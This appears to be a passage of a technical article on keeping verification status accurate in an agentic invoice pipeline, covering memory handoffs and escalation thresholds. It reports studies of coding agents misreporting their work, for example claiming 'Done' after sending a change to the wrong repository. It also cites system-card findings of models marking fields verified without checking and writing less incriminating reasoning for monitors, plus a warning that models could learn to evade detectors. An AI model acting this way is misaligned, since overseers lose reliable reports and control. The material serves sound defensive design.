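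A citation can fail the test even when the answer is right, for instance because the model left out the sentence that defines a term. It can also pass when the answer is wrong. Suppose the agent cites the invoice date and the thirty-day term on an earlier invoice as its sources for the due date. Given those two lines, the model will again arrive at 2 December, even if the supplier changed its terms in October. The paper has a starker example of an uninformative pass. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 3, so a passage containing only the number 3 is enough to reproduce the answer.

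The paper's own software, BLIP, finds a supporting passage without asking the model for a citation. It divides the document into about twenty blocks, ranks them by relevance, and looks for a small set of top-ranked blocks that gives the original answer. Then it deletes sentences from those blocks as long as the answer stays the same. The remaining passage passes the test by construction, and finding it costs about as much as asking the original question. By contrast, deleting one sentence at a time from the full text took over two hours per document in one collection and cost more than a hundred times as much as the question.

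BLIP grew out of a project in which journalists extract officers' names from police files, some of them dozens of pages long. A short passage lets the journalists check a name without reading the whole file. A clerk could confirm a payment term in a forty-page supply contract the same way.

### What coding agents report about their own work

A reader can check a citation by looking up the text, but a claim such as "I checked the account against the register" can only be confirmed from a record of the agent's actions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined such claims in real sessions between software developers and coding agents. From 500 randomly chosen sessions, they obtained 435 work reports, in which agents describe what they have done. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation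 and tool records, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57 reports.

A claim could be unfaithful in two ways:

- **The records contradict it.** One agent reported that the number of open tasks had risen from 6 to 14. It had added four files to the existing six, so there were ten.
- **It goes further than the records.** Another agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real application, and the plugin started in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should now start normally. The user tried it, and it hung.

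A claim of the second kind may be true. If the invoice agent looked up the account number in the register and reported that the account "is still open", it would have overstated its evidence even if the account was open. The annotators didn't count a claim as unfaithful merely because the agent had run no test, and they left a claim unresolved if the necessary records were missing.

To find out what kinds of false claim agents make, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of 339 claims. In each case a user had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Some claims belong to more than one type:

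| Type | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent reported "Done" after 225 tests passed, but had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 45 (13.3%) | The agent counted 14 open tasks instead of ten |
| Faulty technical explanation | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented a suspected cause of silent audio as established |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent called a new version "healthy" on the strength of a check of the old one |

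The 69.3% is the share of false success among unfaithful claims that users noticed. Users who try a broken feature will notice false success sooner than a wrong explanation, so its share among all unfaithful claims could be lower. The 37.24% doesn't depend on what users noticed, but it comes from public software projects whose developers chose to share their logs. It is also a rate per report, and reports contained almost six assessable claims on average, so an agent that fills in one status field per value will be wrong less often per field.

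The examples matter more for status labels than the exact rates do. In most of them, the agent had done real work and run a real check but described the result too broadly. An invoice agent could make the same mistake by marking a whole invoice "verified" after checking only the total. A label that names the source and the test makes this mistake less likely.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate for a narrower fault. The study had coding agents build or improve other agents and compared 61 final reports with the builders' own records. Nine reports (15%) included claims of completed work that the records contradicted. No report that admitted partial failure was contradicted, which suggests that admissions are safer to believe than claims of success, though the sample is small. The delivered agents had the same weakness. In one group of tasks, 13 of 33 reported results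 that their own logs or stored state contradicted. One declared its run complete although four of the five required kinds of output were empty in every test case.

Such claims are hard to check. Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, looked for the code behind ten repairs that an agent on their own platform had reported as successful. In four cases, they did not find it in the named file. For two of these, the code was in a different file. For the third, it was in a folder outside the search, and for the fourth, they could not reproduce their own finding that the code was missing. Ten claims are too few to give a meaningful failure rate, but the last two cases show that a checker also has to record exactly what it tested and where.

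### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues built a checker called FaithDetector on OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. It receives the agent's complete report and the record of everything that happened before the agent wrote it. It picks out the checkable claims, compares them with the record using the four types of error as a guide, and returns a verdict on each with evidence and reasons. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

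On the main score, macro-F1, FaithDetector reached 93.06% and the single question 80.42%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for unfaithful claims and the F1 for faithful ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are justified) and recall (the share of actual cases found), so it is low if either is low.

Most claims are faithful and easy to pass, which raises both averages. The published rates correspond to the following counts, for 484 unfaithful and 1,872 faithful claims:

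| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Single question | 289 | 195 | 78 |

FaithDetector missed about one unfaithful claim in eight, and the single question missed two in five. One claim that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll". The list actually loaded more entries when the user pressed a button. One of the false alarms was about a claim that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does so, but the agent hadn't looked at the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues note that their annotations may share errors with the detector, in which case the real figures would be somewhat worse.

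A checker of this kind needs records to compare with the agent's report, so it can't do its job if the pipeline passes on only the report. Shortened records can also hide errors. In one session, the agent ran a program that looks for faults in code, but kept only the line of output with the number of files checked and a note that no fixes had been applied. The agent reported "All clean", but that line showed only that the program had run, and a later check found a formatting error. For an invoice, the log should therefore keep the whole register entry, with the supplier's name, the account number and the time of the lookup, instead of the model's statement that the details matched.

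Yang and colleagues warn that training models to satisfy the detector could teach them to evade it. They cite an earlier project in which a model that simulated an agent's environment learned to insert assurances of success into its output. These assurances raised its scores from judge models without making the simulation more accurate.

### What the laboratories have found

Developers publish their own tests of a new model in a document called a system card. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included a review of 886 sessions of everyday use inside the company. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, the review found that the model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a much more favourable result from the same card, a 4.6% rate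 of dishonest code summaries, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both findings can be true, because a model may do well on a set test and still skip checks in long, ordinary tasks.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, reports that the model falsely claims to have completed a task less often than previous models, and less often invents inputs it never received. The evidence is an automated audit, which by Anthropic's account has thin coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together, where people and other agents depend most on reports. The card also describes the model as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It more often follows instructions to assert something it knows is false if it judges the harm to be low. If a developer's prompt says "every field must be verified before handoff",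 the model may mark fields as verified without checking them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That total doesn't separate false claims of verification from other misconduct.

Reading a model's written reasoning is another way to check its report, but this method may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning text than its predecessor and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. Anthropic treats a similar ability in Mythos 5.1 as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. A log of tool calls doesn't have this weakness as long as the model can't write to it.

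### Which labels to accept from the model

Since agents mostly err by claiming too much, a pipeline can let the model lower a value's status but never raise it. Using the ranks from the previous section (3 for verified, 2 for inferred, 1 for assumed), the final label is the lower of the model's label and the one set by code:

final label = min(model's label, code's label)

If the model marks the due date "verified", the code finds no test that supports this and leaves the date as "inferred". If the code has verified the total but the model detects a second, handwritten figure on the scan, the model can lower the total to "inferred" and a clerk can check it. The model's report is enough for a warning like this because a mistaken one takes only a few minutes of the clerk's time.

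Different statements by the model call for different evidence:

| Statement by the model | What the pipeline should do |
|---|---|
| "I concluded this from the earlier invoices" | Accept "inferred"; confirm that the cited documents are in the log |
| "The field was empty, so I used the default" | Accept "assumed" |
| "I haven't checked whether the terms have changed" | Accept it and pass it on as an open question |
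| "I checked this against the register" | Require the lookup and a successful comparison in the log |
| "I searched and found nothing" | Require the query, and confirm that its identifier exists |
| "The manager approved this" | Require the approval itself |

The first two rows supply a distinction that code can't reliably make. The model's explanation may be a reconstruction, as in TRACER's training data, so the clerk should use it to decide where to look but shouldn't release a payment on that basis alone. The third row follows Yang and colleagues' proposal that a report state what remains unchecked and the conditions of each completed check.

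A model can also understate what it verified. If developers reward it only for avoiding false claims, it can mark everything "inferred", and the clerk then has to check values that were never in doubt. Yang and colleagues suggest testing for this with three reports on the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one understated. They suggest scoring each report's accuracy separately from the work. In daily use, the company can count how often the model lowers a label and the clerk then finds the value correct.

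## Does the label survive summaries, memory and handoffs?

A value's label can be lost at the next step even if it was correct. Agents rarely pass on the full record, because long inputs are slow and expensive to process. Instead, a language model shortens the record, first into a summary for the next step and later into a note for long-term memory.

Suppose no clerk has noticed that the packaging supplier moved to fourteen-day terms in October, and the pipeline passes on its results as ordinary text. A second invoice from the supplier, dated 14 November, then goes to a different agent:

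| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Reading step, first invoice | "No due date given. Probably 30 days, as on earlier invoices, so 2 December (inferred)." |
| Summary for the payment step | "4,820 euros, probably 30 days, due 2 December." |
| Memory note | "Packaging supplier: payment terms 30 days." |
| Second agent, second invoice | "Due on the 14th of December, under the terms on file." |

Each version looks like a fair summary of the one before, but a guess is now recorded as a payment term. The second invoice was due on 28 November, so the company pays it sixteen days late. If code sets labels by searching for a source, and it accepts the memory note as a source for payment terms, it will find an exact match and mark the wrong date "verified".

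### How often the status disappears

In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) measured the loss of the "(UNVERIFIED)" label from claims that somebody had authorised an action. Small open models rewrote each labelled claim as a summary or a memory note. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, then judged whether a reader could still tell that the claim was unverified. The judges didn't know which model had written each text.

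Five summarisers lost the status in 10% to 13% of 60 outputs, a range that reflects disagreements between the two judges. Nearly all the losses came from the smallest model. Memory notes did much worse, with 50 notes from each of five models:

| Model that wrote the notes | Exact mark missing | Status lost in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88% | 60% |
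| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 90% |

The two columns differ because a model may replace the mark with other words, such as "not yet confirmed". A company that searched its notes only for the word "unverified" would overestimate how often the status is lost. Llama-3.1-8B lost the status in 90% of its notes but in none of its twelve summaries, so the type of rewriting seems to matter at least as much as the model. All these models are small (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and date from 2024, so newer and larger ones may keep the status more often.

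A summary can also keep a caveat without showing which claim it applies to. One summary stated that the action "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." The first sentence reads as settled, and it's unclear what lacks verification. Similarly, if an invoice summary listed the total, the account and the due date, then ended with "some details unconfirmed", the payment step would have no way to determine which of the three to check. Hu found that models approved many more risky actions when the unverified status was missing, and that a detached caveat reversed little of that increase.

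Mem0 and LangMem, commercial products that use a language model to turn conversations into stored facts, make similar errors. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave them four sessions that mentioned early on that a colleague, Alice, was an administrator. She had since lost those rights, but in a session the agent never received. Both products stored her promotion as a plain fact every time, and an agent that relied on the notes wrongly granted 69% of access requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem. When the correction appeared in the same session, both products updated the record and the agent wrongly granted none of the sixteen requests. Likewise, the supplier's new terms never reach the memory note because they are recorded only in a contract folder.

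The risk of losing the label depends on the source material. In *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026), a lost hedge, attribution or similar qualifier explained 55% of the faulty memory notes drawn from hearsay in conversations, but only 7% of the faulty notes drawn from business email. These percentages don't show how many notes were faulty. Invoices resemble business email, but an agent's remarks about its own guesses ("probably 30 days") are closer to hearsay.

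### Errors that change form

A wrong value becomes harder to spot once later steps have calculated with it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that turned company filings into short financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for consistency. Each agent saw only the text from the agent before it.

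After the researcher agent's step, software altered 346 figures, most of them by 15% to 40%. Singh and Pawar give the example of Boeing's cost of goods sold, which was changed from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a rise of 8.3% from the wrong figure, and the writer attributes the rise to supply problems. The reviewer has no filings to check the figure against and praises the analysis.

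They tested two ways of finding the errors at each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, while a simple program compared numbers with reference data:

| Text checked | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Neither method found 82 of the errors (23.7%) in the final text. The largest drop came when the analyst turned figures into calculations, because a checker then has to work backwards from a percentage to the figure it was calculated from.

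Singh and Pawar then ran the chain with Gemini 2.5 Flash and had code compare the numbers at every handoff and pass on corrections. With these checks, 16.2% of the errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no check. They attribute the difference to when the checks ran, but the final check could not correct the errors it detected. The program in the first experiment still found 67.1% of the errors in the finished reports, so a final check that could send a report back for correction would probably have left far fewer than 58.4% of the errors.

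The first handoff check did most of the work. It caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%. Singh and Pawar predict survival by multiplying the shares of errors that escape each check:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

The measured 16.2% is higher than the 10.6% obtained by multiplication. The paper attributes the difference to rounding and changes in number format, but the multiplication also assumes that a later check is just as likely to catch an error that earlier checks missed. The later checks caught almost nothing that the first had missed. A company that can afford only one check should therefore compare the invoice agent's values with the documents before the first handoff.

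In 87 of 266 interventions, the handoff checks also left a gap in the report because the next agent removed the wrong number without adding the right one. The agents exchanged only free text, and Singh and Pawar didn't test whether handoffs with separate data fields would prevent the problem. They also didn't test changes below 5%, which would be harder to catch.

### Why a copy is not a second source

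Several agents often share one memory, and a guess stored there can seem to gain support as they repeat it. Suppose a term is equally likely to be thirty or fourteen days, and a source reports the right one nine times out of ten. One report of thirty days makes the odds 9 to 1, or 90%. A second, independent report makes them 81 to 1, or almost 99%. If the second agent copied the first report, the odds stay at 9 to 1, because it would have written "thirty days" whether or not that was true, but software that counts the two notes as independent would still report almost 99%.

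Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, using their Correlated Promotion Benchmark. Teams of six agents read invented source material and proposed claims for a shared memory over six rounds. An admission policy decided which claims to store, and another agent then answered questions using only the memory. Li and colleagues ran the test with Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Claude Opus 5.

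When the memory held a single false belief and no competing true one, the answering agent repeated it in 97% to 99% of probes, depending on the model. Claude Opus 5 did no better than the small models here. When a true belief was stored beside the false one, only 15% of answers gave the false value alone, though many others gave both values.

For comparison, Li and colleagues stopped the agents from reading the shared memory. Claude's agents then proposed 2.2 claims per run instead of 8.3, but the number of false claims stored hardly changed (27 instead of 28). Most of the claims the agents had been adding were repeats, which increased agreement but introduced few new errors.

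The admission policies each failed in a different way:

- **Source type.** This policy stored a claim only if it had fresh support from a source marked as authoritative and nothing contradicted it. The answering agent gave false answers in 6% to 9% of probes, against 22% to 47% for the other policies that still answered regularly. The policy also admitted only 13% to 48% of the true claims, depending on the model.
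- **Two independent sources.** These policies treated near-identical texts as one source. They blocked word-for-word copies but usually admitted reworded ones, and they stored at most 13% of true claims.
- **Perfect knowledge of copying.** A test version that knew which texts were copies blocked all of them, reworded or not. It still admitted a false claim in 95% of cases when a second source had stated it independently.

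The source-type policy depended on accurate labels. When Li and colleagues marked a reworded copy of a false claim as an official register document, the share of false answers rose from zero to 70%. In the invoice pipeline, the code that writes a memory record must therefore set its source type. If an agent could label its own note "supplier contract", the thirty-day guess would pass. Notes that trace back to the same earlier invoices count as one source, as in He and Yu's scheme.

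### A field that the summariser cannot rewrite

One remedy is to store the status as a labelled field instead of a remark in a sentence. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in both forms, with the same content, and had a model compress each one together with seven unrelated notes. The model had only 25 or 12 words for the whole set. A reader model then judged whether the stored text still showed how certain the claim was:

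| Model | Status kept, labelled field | Status kept, remark in brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% |

Lengthening the bracketed remark didn't help, so the labelled fields' advantage doesn't come from extra words. In an earlier run with only ten claims, the difference was 3.7 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Under such tight limits, even the labelled fields often disappeared, sometimes along with the whole claim.

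The safer design keeps the field away from the language model altogether. The model can shorten the description, while ordinary code copies the value, status and source into the new record:

```
payment terms, packaging supplier
  note:    thirty days on earlier invoices
  value:   30 days
  status:  inferred
  source:  T2 (earlier invoices)
  as of:   3 Nov 2026
```

Hu likewise recommends attaching the status to each claim as structured data and having the step that approves an action read that data directly. Hu didn't build or test such a system. With one in the invoice pipeline, the weakest-label rule would make the second due date "inferred" too, regardless of the summary's wording.

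Code can also compare each new note with its source before storing it. The checker that Kwon released with *FACTWASH* uses word lists to look for lost qualifiers. The lists work well for negation, because English has few ways to say "not". They found only 66% of hedges and 49% of attributions in texts by other authors, since people express doubt in many ways. On real memory notes, about one warning in four was a false alarm, so the checker is better suited to flagging notes for review than to blocking them.

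### Keeping the evidence

A memory note that records only a conclusion may be impossible to correct. *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) gives the example of an order for seven notebooks at 4 dollars and nine pens at 2 dollars, with a wrong total of 55 dollars. A model that learns of a mistake in the price of the pens can work out the right total, 46 dollars, if the note keeps the items and prices, but not if it keeps only the total.

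Four of the eight models in Kwon's test confidently repeated the wrong total, although they declined to answer when the memory was empty. The other four usually declined in both cases. But when the output format required a value and offered no way to decline, they also gave the inherited wrong value 72% to 100% of the time. Payment software often requires a due date, so that field should accept "unknown".

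For the supplier, a better note would be "invoices from June, August and September allowed 30 days". It takes few extra words, and the second agent can see that none of the evidence is from October or later. Kwon found that when a weak model wrote the notes, a one-line instruction to keep the source instead of the conclusion let models recover the right answer in 49% to 88% of cases. The method works less well if the source is too long to fit.

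A system can keep both summaries and full records instead of choosing between them. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, which stores conversations in a log that nobody can alter and links every summary to the pages behind it. A small model decides whether the summaries are enough to answer a question. If not, the system reads the linked pages. In one example, a summary reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", which isn't enough information to answer a user who asks whether a snack is safe.

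On a benchmark of long conversations, TierMem answered 85.1% of questions correctly, against 87.3% when the system always read the log and 75.5% with summaries alone. Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem used 54.1% less input text than always reading the full log. The saving drops to about 46% after counting the text the small model reads to decide whether to open the log, which their figure omits. The small model also failed to open the log for 28% of the questions that needed it. For payments, a safer approach is a fixed rule that the software opens the original document whenever a field that affects the payment is not verified.

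### When a verified value expires

A label can survive every handoff and still go out of date, as the bank account's could between the register match and the payment. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *WorldLines*, face the same problem with a household robot that sees a laptop on the sofa and then leaves the room. Their memory system, ObsMem, keeps a permanent record of events and gives each fact one of four states. The third column applies their rules to the bank account:

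| State | Rule for the robot | Bank account |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | The robot saw the fact itself, and nothing since could have changed it | Register match, no news from the supplier |
| Stale | Something since could have changed it, or the robot only heard about it | The supplier announces a new accounts department |
| Uncertain | Many such events have occurred, or fewer events involving several people | The supplier merges, moves and changes its contact person |
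| Contradicted | Other evidence conflicts with it | A new invoice gives a different account |

The software tests for contradiction first, then for uncertainty and staleness. Developers choose how many events make a fact uncertain. The software updates the current state with each new observation but keeps the old ones, so a robot can still report where a laptop was yesterday.

These rules depend on noticing events that might matter. A robot may see somebody enter the living room, but a company gets no signal when a supplier closes an account, so the invoice pipeline also needs a time limit, such as repeating the register lookup on the day of payment.

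When a fact changes, the system should keep the old version with its dates. *MemStrata*, the design in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), does this instead of deleting old facts. The record would show payment terms of thirty days until October and fourteen days afterwards, so the agent could still apply the right term to a September invoice. The paper also found that using a language model to check whether retrieved facts were relevant didn't solve the problem of outdated ones. Both the old and new terms are relevant to a question about payment terms, and only the dates distinguish them.

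*PACMI* (2026) adapts the earlier withdrawal rule to give each value that depends on the old term an updated validity state. It starts with dependency links that annotators have already marked, but a working pipeline would have to record those links itself.

Code should trigger these checks, because agents may not choose to make them. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) cites a finding by Nakayashiki that agents with a limited number of checks use them mostly on memories that support their current plan. They check a memory far less often when it states a constraint that matters to the decision. An agent that has planned a payment for 14 December may therefore never check the thirty-day term.

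### Keeping more than one possibility

Memory can also store several possible values instead of one. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent whose calls to a service time out. If it stores "the service failed", it avoids the service from then on and never discovers that the fault was temporary. Their system, BeliefMem, stores both "permanent failure" and "temporary limit", each with a probability, and shows both to the agent.

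When new evidence of strength Δ supports a candidate with probability *p*, BeliefMem calculates:

new *p* = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

If "thirty days" starts at 0.6 and a new invoice supports it with strength 0.5, the probability rises to 0.8. A second such invoice raises it to 0.9. The formula treats every observation as independent, so two copied memory notes would raise the probability just as much unless the software recognised them as copies. The probabilities of rival candidates don't have to add up to 1. Liao and colleagues report that this method had the best average results of those they compared on long conversations and a text-based household game. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* that agents in similar games did better when they could ask what was still uncertain, although the researchers had built the probabilities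 by hand.

The benefit of probability updates depends on having a reliability estimate for each observation. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), the updates made no difference on ordinary conversation questions, which seldom contain conflicting evidence. On a test built around contradictions and outdated facts, they scored 100, against 67 for a memory that always kept the latest statement and 90 for a language model reading the raw records. But when the software estimated reliability from wording alone, it gave a false but confident statement a rating of 0.96. The proposed correction uses the lower of the source's rating and the wording's rating. A memory note that states "payment terms 30 days" without a hedge would then rank no higher than the guess it came from.

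## How is the confidence threshold for escalation worked out?

The company sets the threshold at the confidence level where letting the agent act costs as much as asking a person.

Suppose a clerk takes nine minutes to review an invoice and earns $40 an hour, so a review costs $6. (The company keeps its books in dollars, though the packaging supplier bills in euros.) *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, prices reviews in the same way, as review time multiplied by the hourly rate. Let *r* be the cost of a review, *w* the cost of a wrong payment, and *p* the probability that the agent's payment is right. Acting then costs (1 − *p*) × *w* on average, and escalating costs *r*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *w* < *r*, which rearranges to:

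act when *p* > 1 − *r*/*w*

| Cost of an error | Threshold with a $6 review | Average cost of acting at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 80% | $3 |
| $60 | 90% | $6 |
| $300 | 98% | $30 |

If an error costs less than the review, the threshold falls below zero and the agent should always act. For example, nine minutes of a clerk's time costs more than the $4 late fee that a review might prevent.

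The rule assumes that the company knows both costs, but it often doesn't. It also assumes that the clerk is always right and that the agent's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that the agent is right in about 90% of the cases it scores at 90%.

### Chow's rule

The formula comes from pattern recognition, where C. K. Chow studied machines that may refuse to classify an unclear input. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits a 1957 paper by Chow with the optimal rule when each refusal carries a fixed loss. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes the optimal rejection rule and the general relation between error and refusal rates. Under Chow's rule, the machine refuses whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from refusing. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of *c*, the machine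 answers only when its confidence is above 1 − *c*, so *c* corresponds to *r*/*w*.

A company that can't estimate what a review costs can start from a target instead. It can fix the selective risk, which is the error rate among the cases the agent handles alone, and maximise coverage, the share of cases the agent handles alone. Or it can fix the coverage and minimise the selective risk. Franc, Prusa and Voracek proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a cutoff on the expected loss of each case.

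A cutoff based on a target error rate can differ a lot from one based on costs. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of 900 invoices and 92% sure of another 100, and the company accepts an error rate of 2%. If the agent pays all 1,000, it makes about 17 errors, or 1.7%, which meets the target. But if an error costs $300, paying one of the 100 doubtful invoices without review costs $24 on average in errors, while reviewing it costs $6. Those 100 should go to the clerk, even though the 900 surer invoices keep the overall error rate below 2%.

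### What a biased score costs

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) restates the rule for agents based on language models. Its first theorem proves that when scores are calibrated, 1 − *r*/*w* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. Its second proves that when scores are always too high or too low by the same amount, expected cost rises with the size of that bias.

If an error costs $60 and sending an invoice to the clerk costs $6, the threshold is 90%. If the scores are five points too high, the agent acts whenever the true probability exceeds 85%. Acting on an invoice with a true probability of 86% costs $8.40 on average, which is $2.40 more than sending it to the clerk. If the scores are five points too low, the agent sends an invoice with a true probability of 94% to the clerk, although acting would have cost only $3.60 on average.

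When an error costs $300, the overconfident agent pays invoices with as little as a 93% chance of being right, so errors cost up to $21 per payment on average. The underconfident agent escalates every invoice because its scores never exceed 95%, and the threshold is 98%.

A company that has measured a constant bias in its agent's confidence scores can subtract it, but real scores tend to be off by different amounts for different kinds of case. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's single threshold does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of data. For example, a company whose agent is overconfident about scanned invoices could set a higher threshold for them.

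The threshold should sit in the company's software, not the model, because DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that models apply widely different thresholds when left to decide for themselves. In *GLiDE*, Allahyar, White and colleagues (2026) describe models that return a probability for each option, so the application can change its threshold without retraining the model. They distinguish this from an "I don't know" option, which the model learns to choose during training and which doesn't adjust when costs change.

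### When the reviewer can be wrong

Clerks make mistakes too. If the clerk is right with probability *h*, and a mistake by the clerk costs as much as one by the agent, escalating costs *r* + (1 − *h*) × *w*. Acting still costs (1 − *p*) × *w*, so the rule becomes:

act when *p* > *h* − *r*/*w*

If the clerk is right 95% of the time and an error costs $300, the threshold is 0.95 − 0.02, or 93%, instead of 98%. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) derives the same formula for a small model that hands its task to a larger one, replacing *h* with the larger model's accuracy.

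This threshold never exceeds the reviewer's accuracy, however much an error costs. If the agent's confidence is 97% and the clerk is right 95% of the time, a review makes an error more likely and costs $6.

The threshold depends on the clerk's accuracy on escalated invoices, which are usually the difficult ones. In Shaikh's test on programming tasks, the larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 55.7% of those the smaller model had failed. If the clerk is right on 95% of all invoices but only 85% of the escalated ones, the threshold for a $300 error drops to 83%.

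Shaikh also gives an upper limit on the cost of poor scores. At this threshold, they add at most *w* times the average gap between the estimated and the true probability to the cost per case. If an error costs $300 and the average gap is two percentage points, the limit is $6 per invoice, the same as the cost of a review.

### Separate thresholds for separate actions

The same information can be reliable enough for one action but not for another. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a confidence of 0.72. The agent can send routine printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable.

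A test of this used a program called AMV-Guard, which decides before each action whether to check the facts behind it. In one experiment, only the size of the possible loss changed. AMV-Guard checked 0% of cases when the possible loss was low, 15.8% when it was medium and 62.8% when it was high. When the possible loss was high, its rate of harmful actions was 0%, compared with 64.2% for a version that ignored the size of the loss.

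A company can't set a cost for every possible action, so it has to group actions together. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts tool calls into four tiers by how hard they are to reverse and how much they affect. Searching a calendar is in the lowest tier, saving an unsent draft is one tier up, and permanently deleting a file is in the highest. The tier depends on the arguments as well as the tool, because reading one record and exporting thousands may use the same tool. For the invoice agent, a payment scheduled for next week might carry an error cost of $30, because the clerk can still cancel it, while an instant transfer might carry one of $300. With a reliable clerk, the thresholds would be 80% and 98%.

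A single action may also need different thresholds for different fields. Suppose the agent is 99% sure of the total, 99% sure of the due date and 70% sure of the bank account. The average is 89%, which clears an 80% threshold even though a wrong account number is the error most likely to lose the money. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Beyond Aggregate Risk* by giving each kind of field its own threshold and permitted error rate. In their tests with six language models, this kept errors within the permitted rates more consistently than the other methods they evaluated.

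### Acting, escalating and declining

An agent can also drop a case without escalating it. A company that receives fake bills may want the agent to discard the obvious ones, which requires two cutoffs.

Let *p* now be the probability that a bill is genuine, and *d* the cost of refusing a genuine one. Refusing costs *p* × *d* on average, so it beats a review when *p* < *r*/*d*. With a $6 review by a reliable clerk, $60 for refusing a genuine bill and $300 for paying a fake one, the agent should:

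- refuse the bill below 10%;
- ask the clerk between 10% and 98%;
- pay above 98%.

If both errors are equally serious, this becomes the two-sided form of Chow's rule in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), with cutoffs at *c* and 1 − *c*. According to that paper, the software only has to determine which side of a cutoff a case falls on. With a cutoff of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

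At weekends, when no clerk is available, only paying and refusing remain. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) gives the threshold for such a choice:

pay when *p* ≥ *w*/(*w* + *d*)

Here that is 300/360, or 83%. At this point both choices cost $50 on average, so the company should never pay more than $50 for a review.

A fallible clerk adds a limit at the other end. Take a bill that is 90% likely to be genuine, and a clerk who judges 95% of genuine bills and 95% of fakes correctly:

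| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Pay | 0.1 × *w* |
| Ask the clerk | $6 + $2.70 for genuine bills refused + 0.005 × *w* for fakes passed |
| Refuse | $54 |

Paying without asking is cheapest if a fake bill would cost up to about $92, and asking the clerk is cheapest if it would cost between about $92 and $9,060. Above that, the agent should refuse without asking, because even a bill the clerk has approved is too risky. Wang and colleagues prove that a similar model has the same three ranges, provided the check is cheap and reliable enough. In practice, a company would look for a better check before refusing a $10,000 bill that is probably genuine.

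### Stopping part-way through a task

So far the agent has finished its work before deciding. Shaikh studied a small model that can hand over to a larger one while it is still writing. After each piece of text, software takes a signal such as how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next pieces. From this it updates *B*, the probability that the finished answer will be right:

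new log(*B*/(1 − *B*)) = old log(*B*/(1 − *B*)) + log(*f*₁/*f*₀)

Here *f*₁ is how common the signal is in runs that succeed, and *f*₀ is how common it is in runs that fail. Both come from past runs with known results, because a model's confidence does not always match its accuracy.

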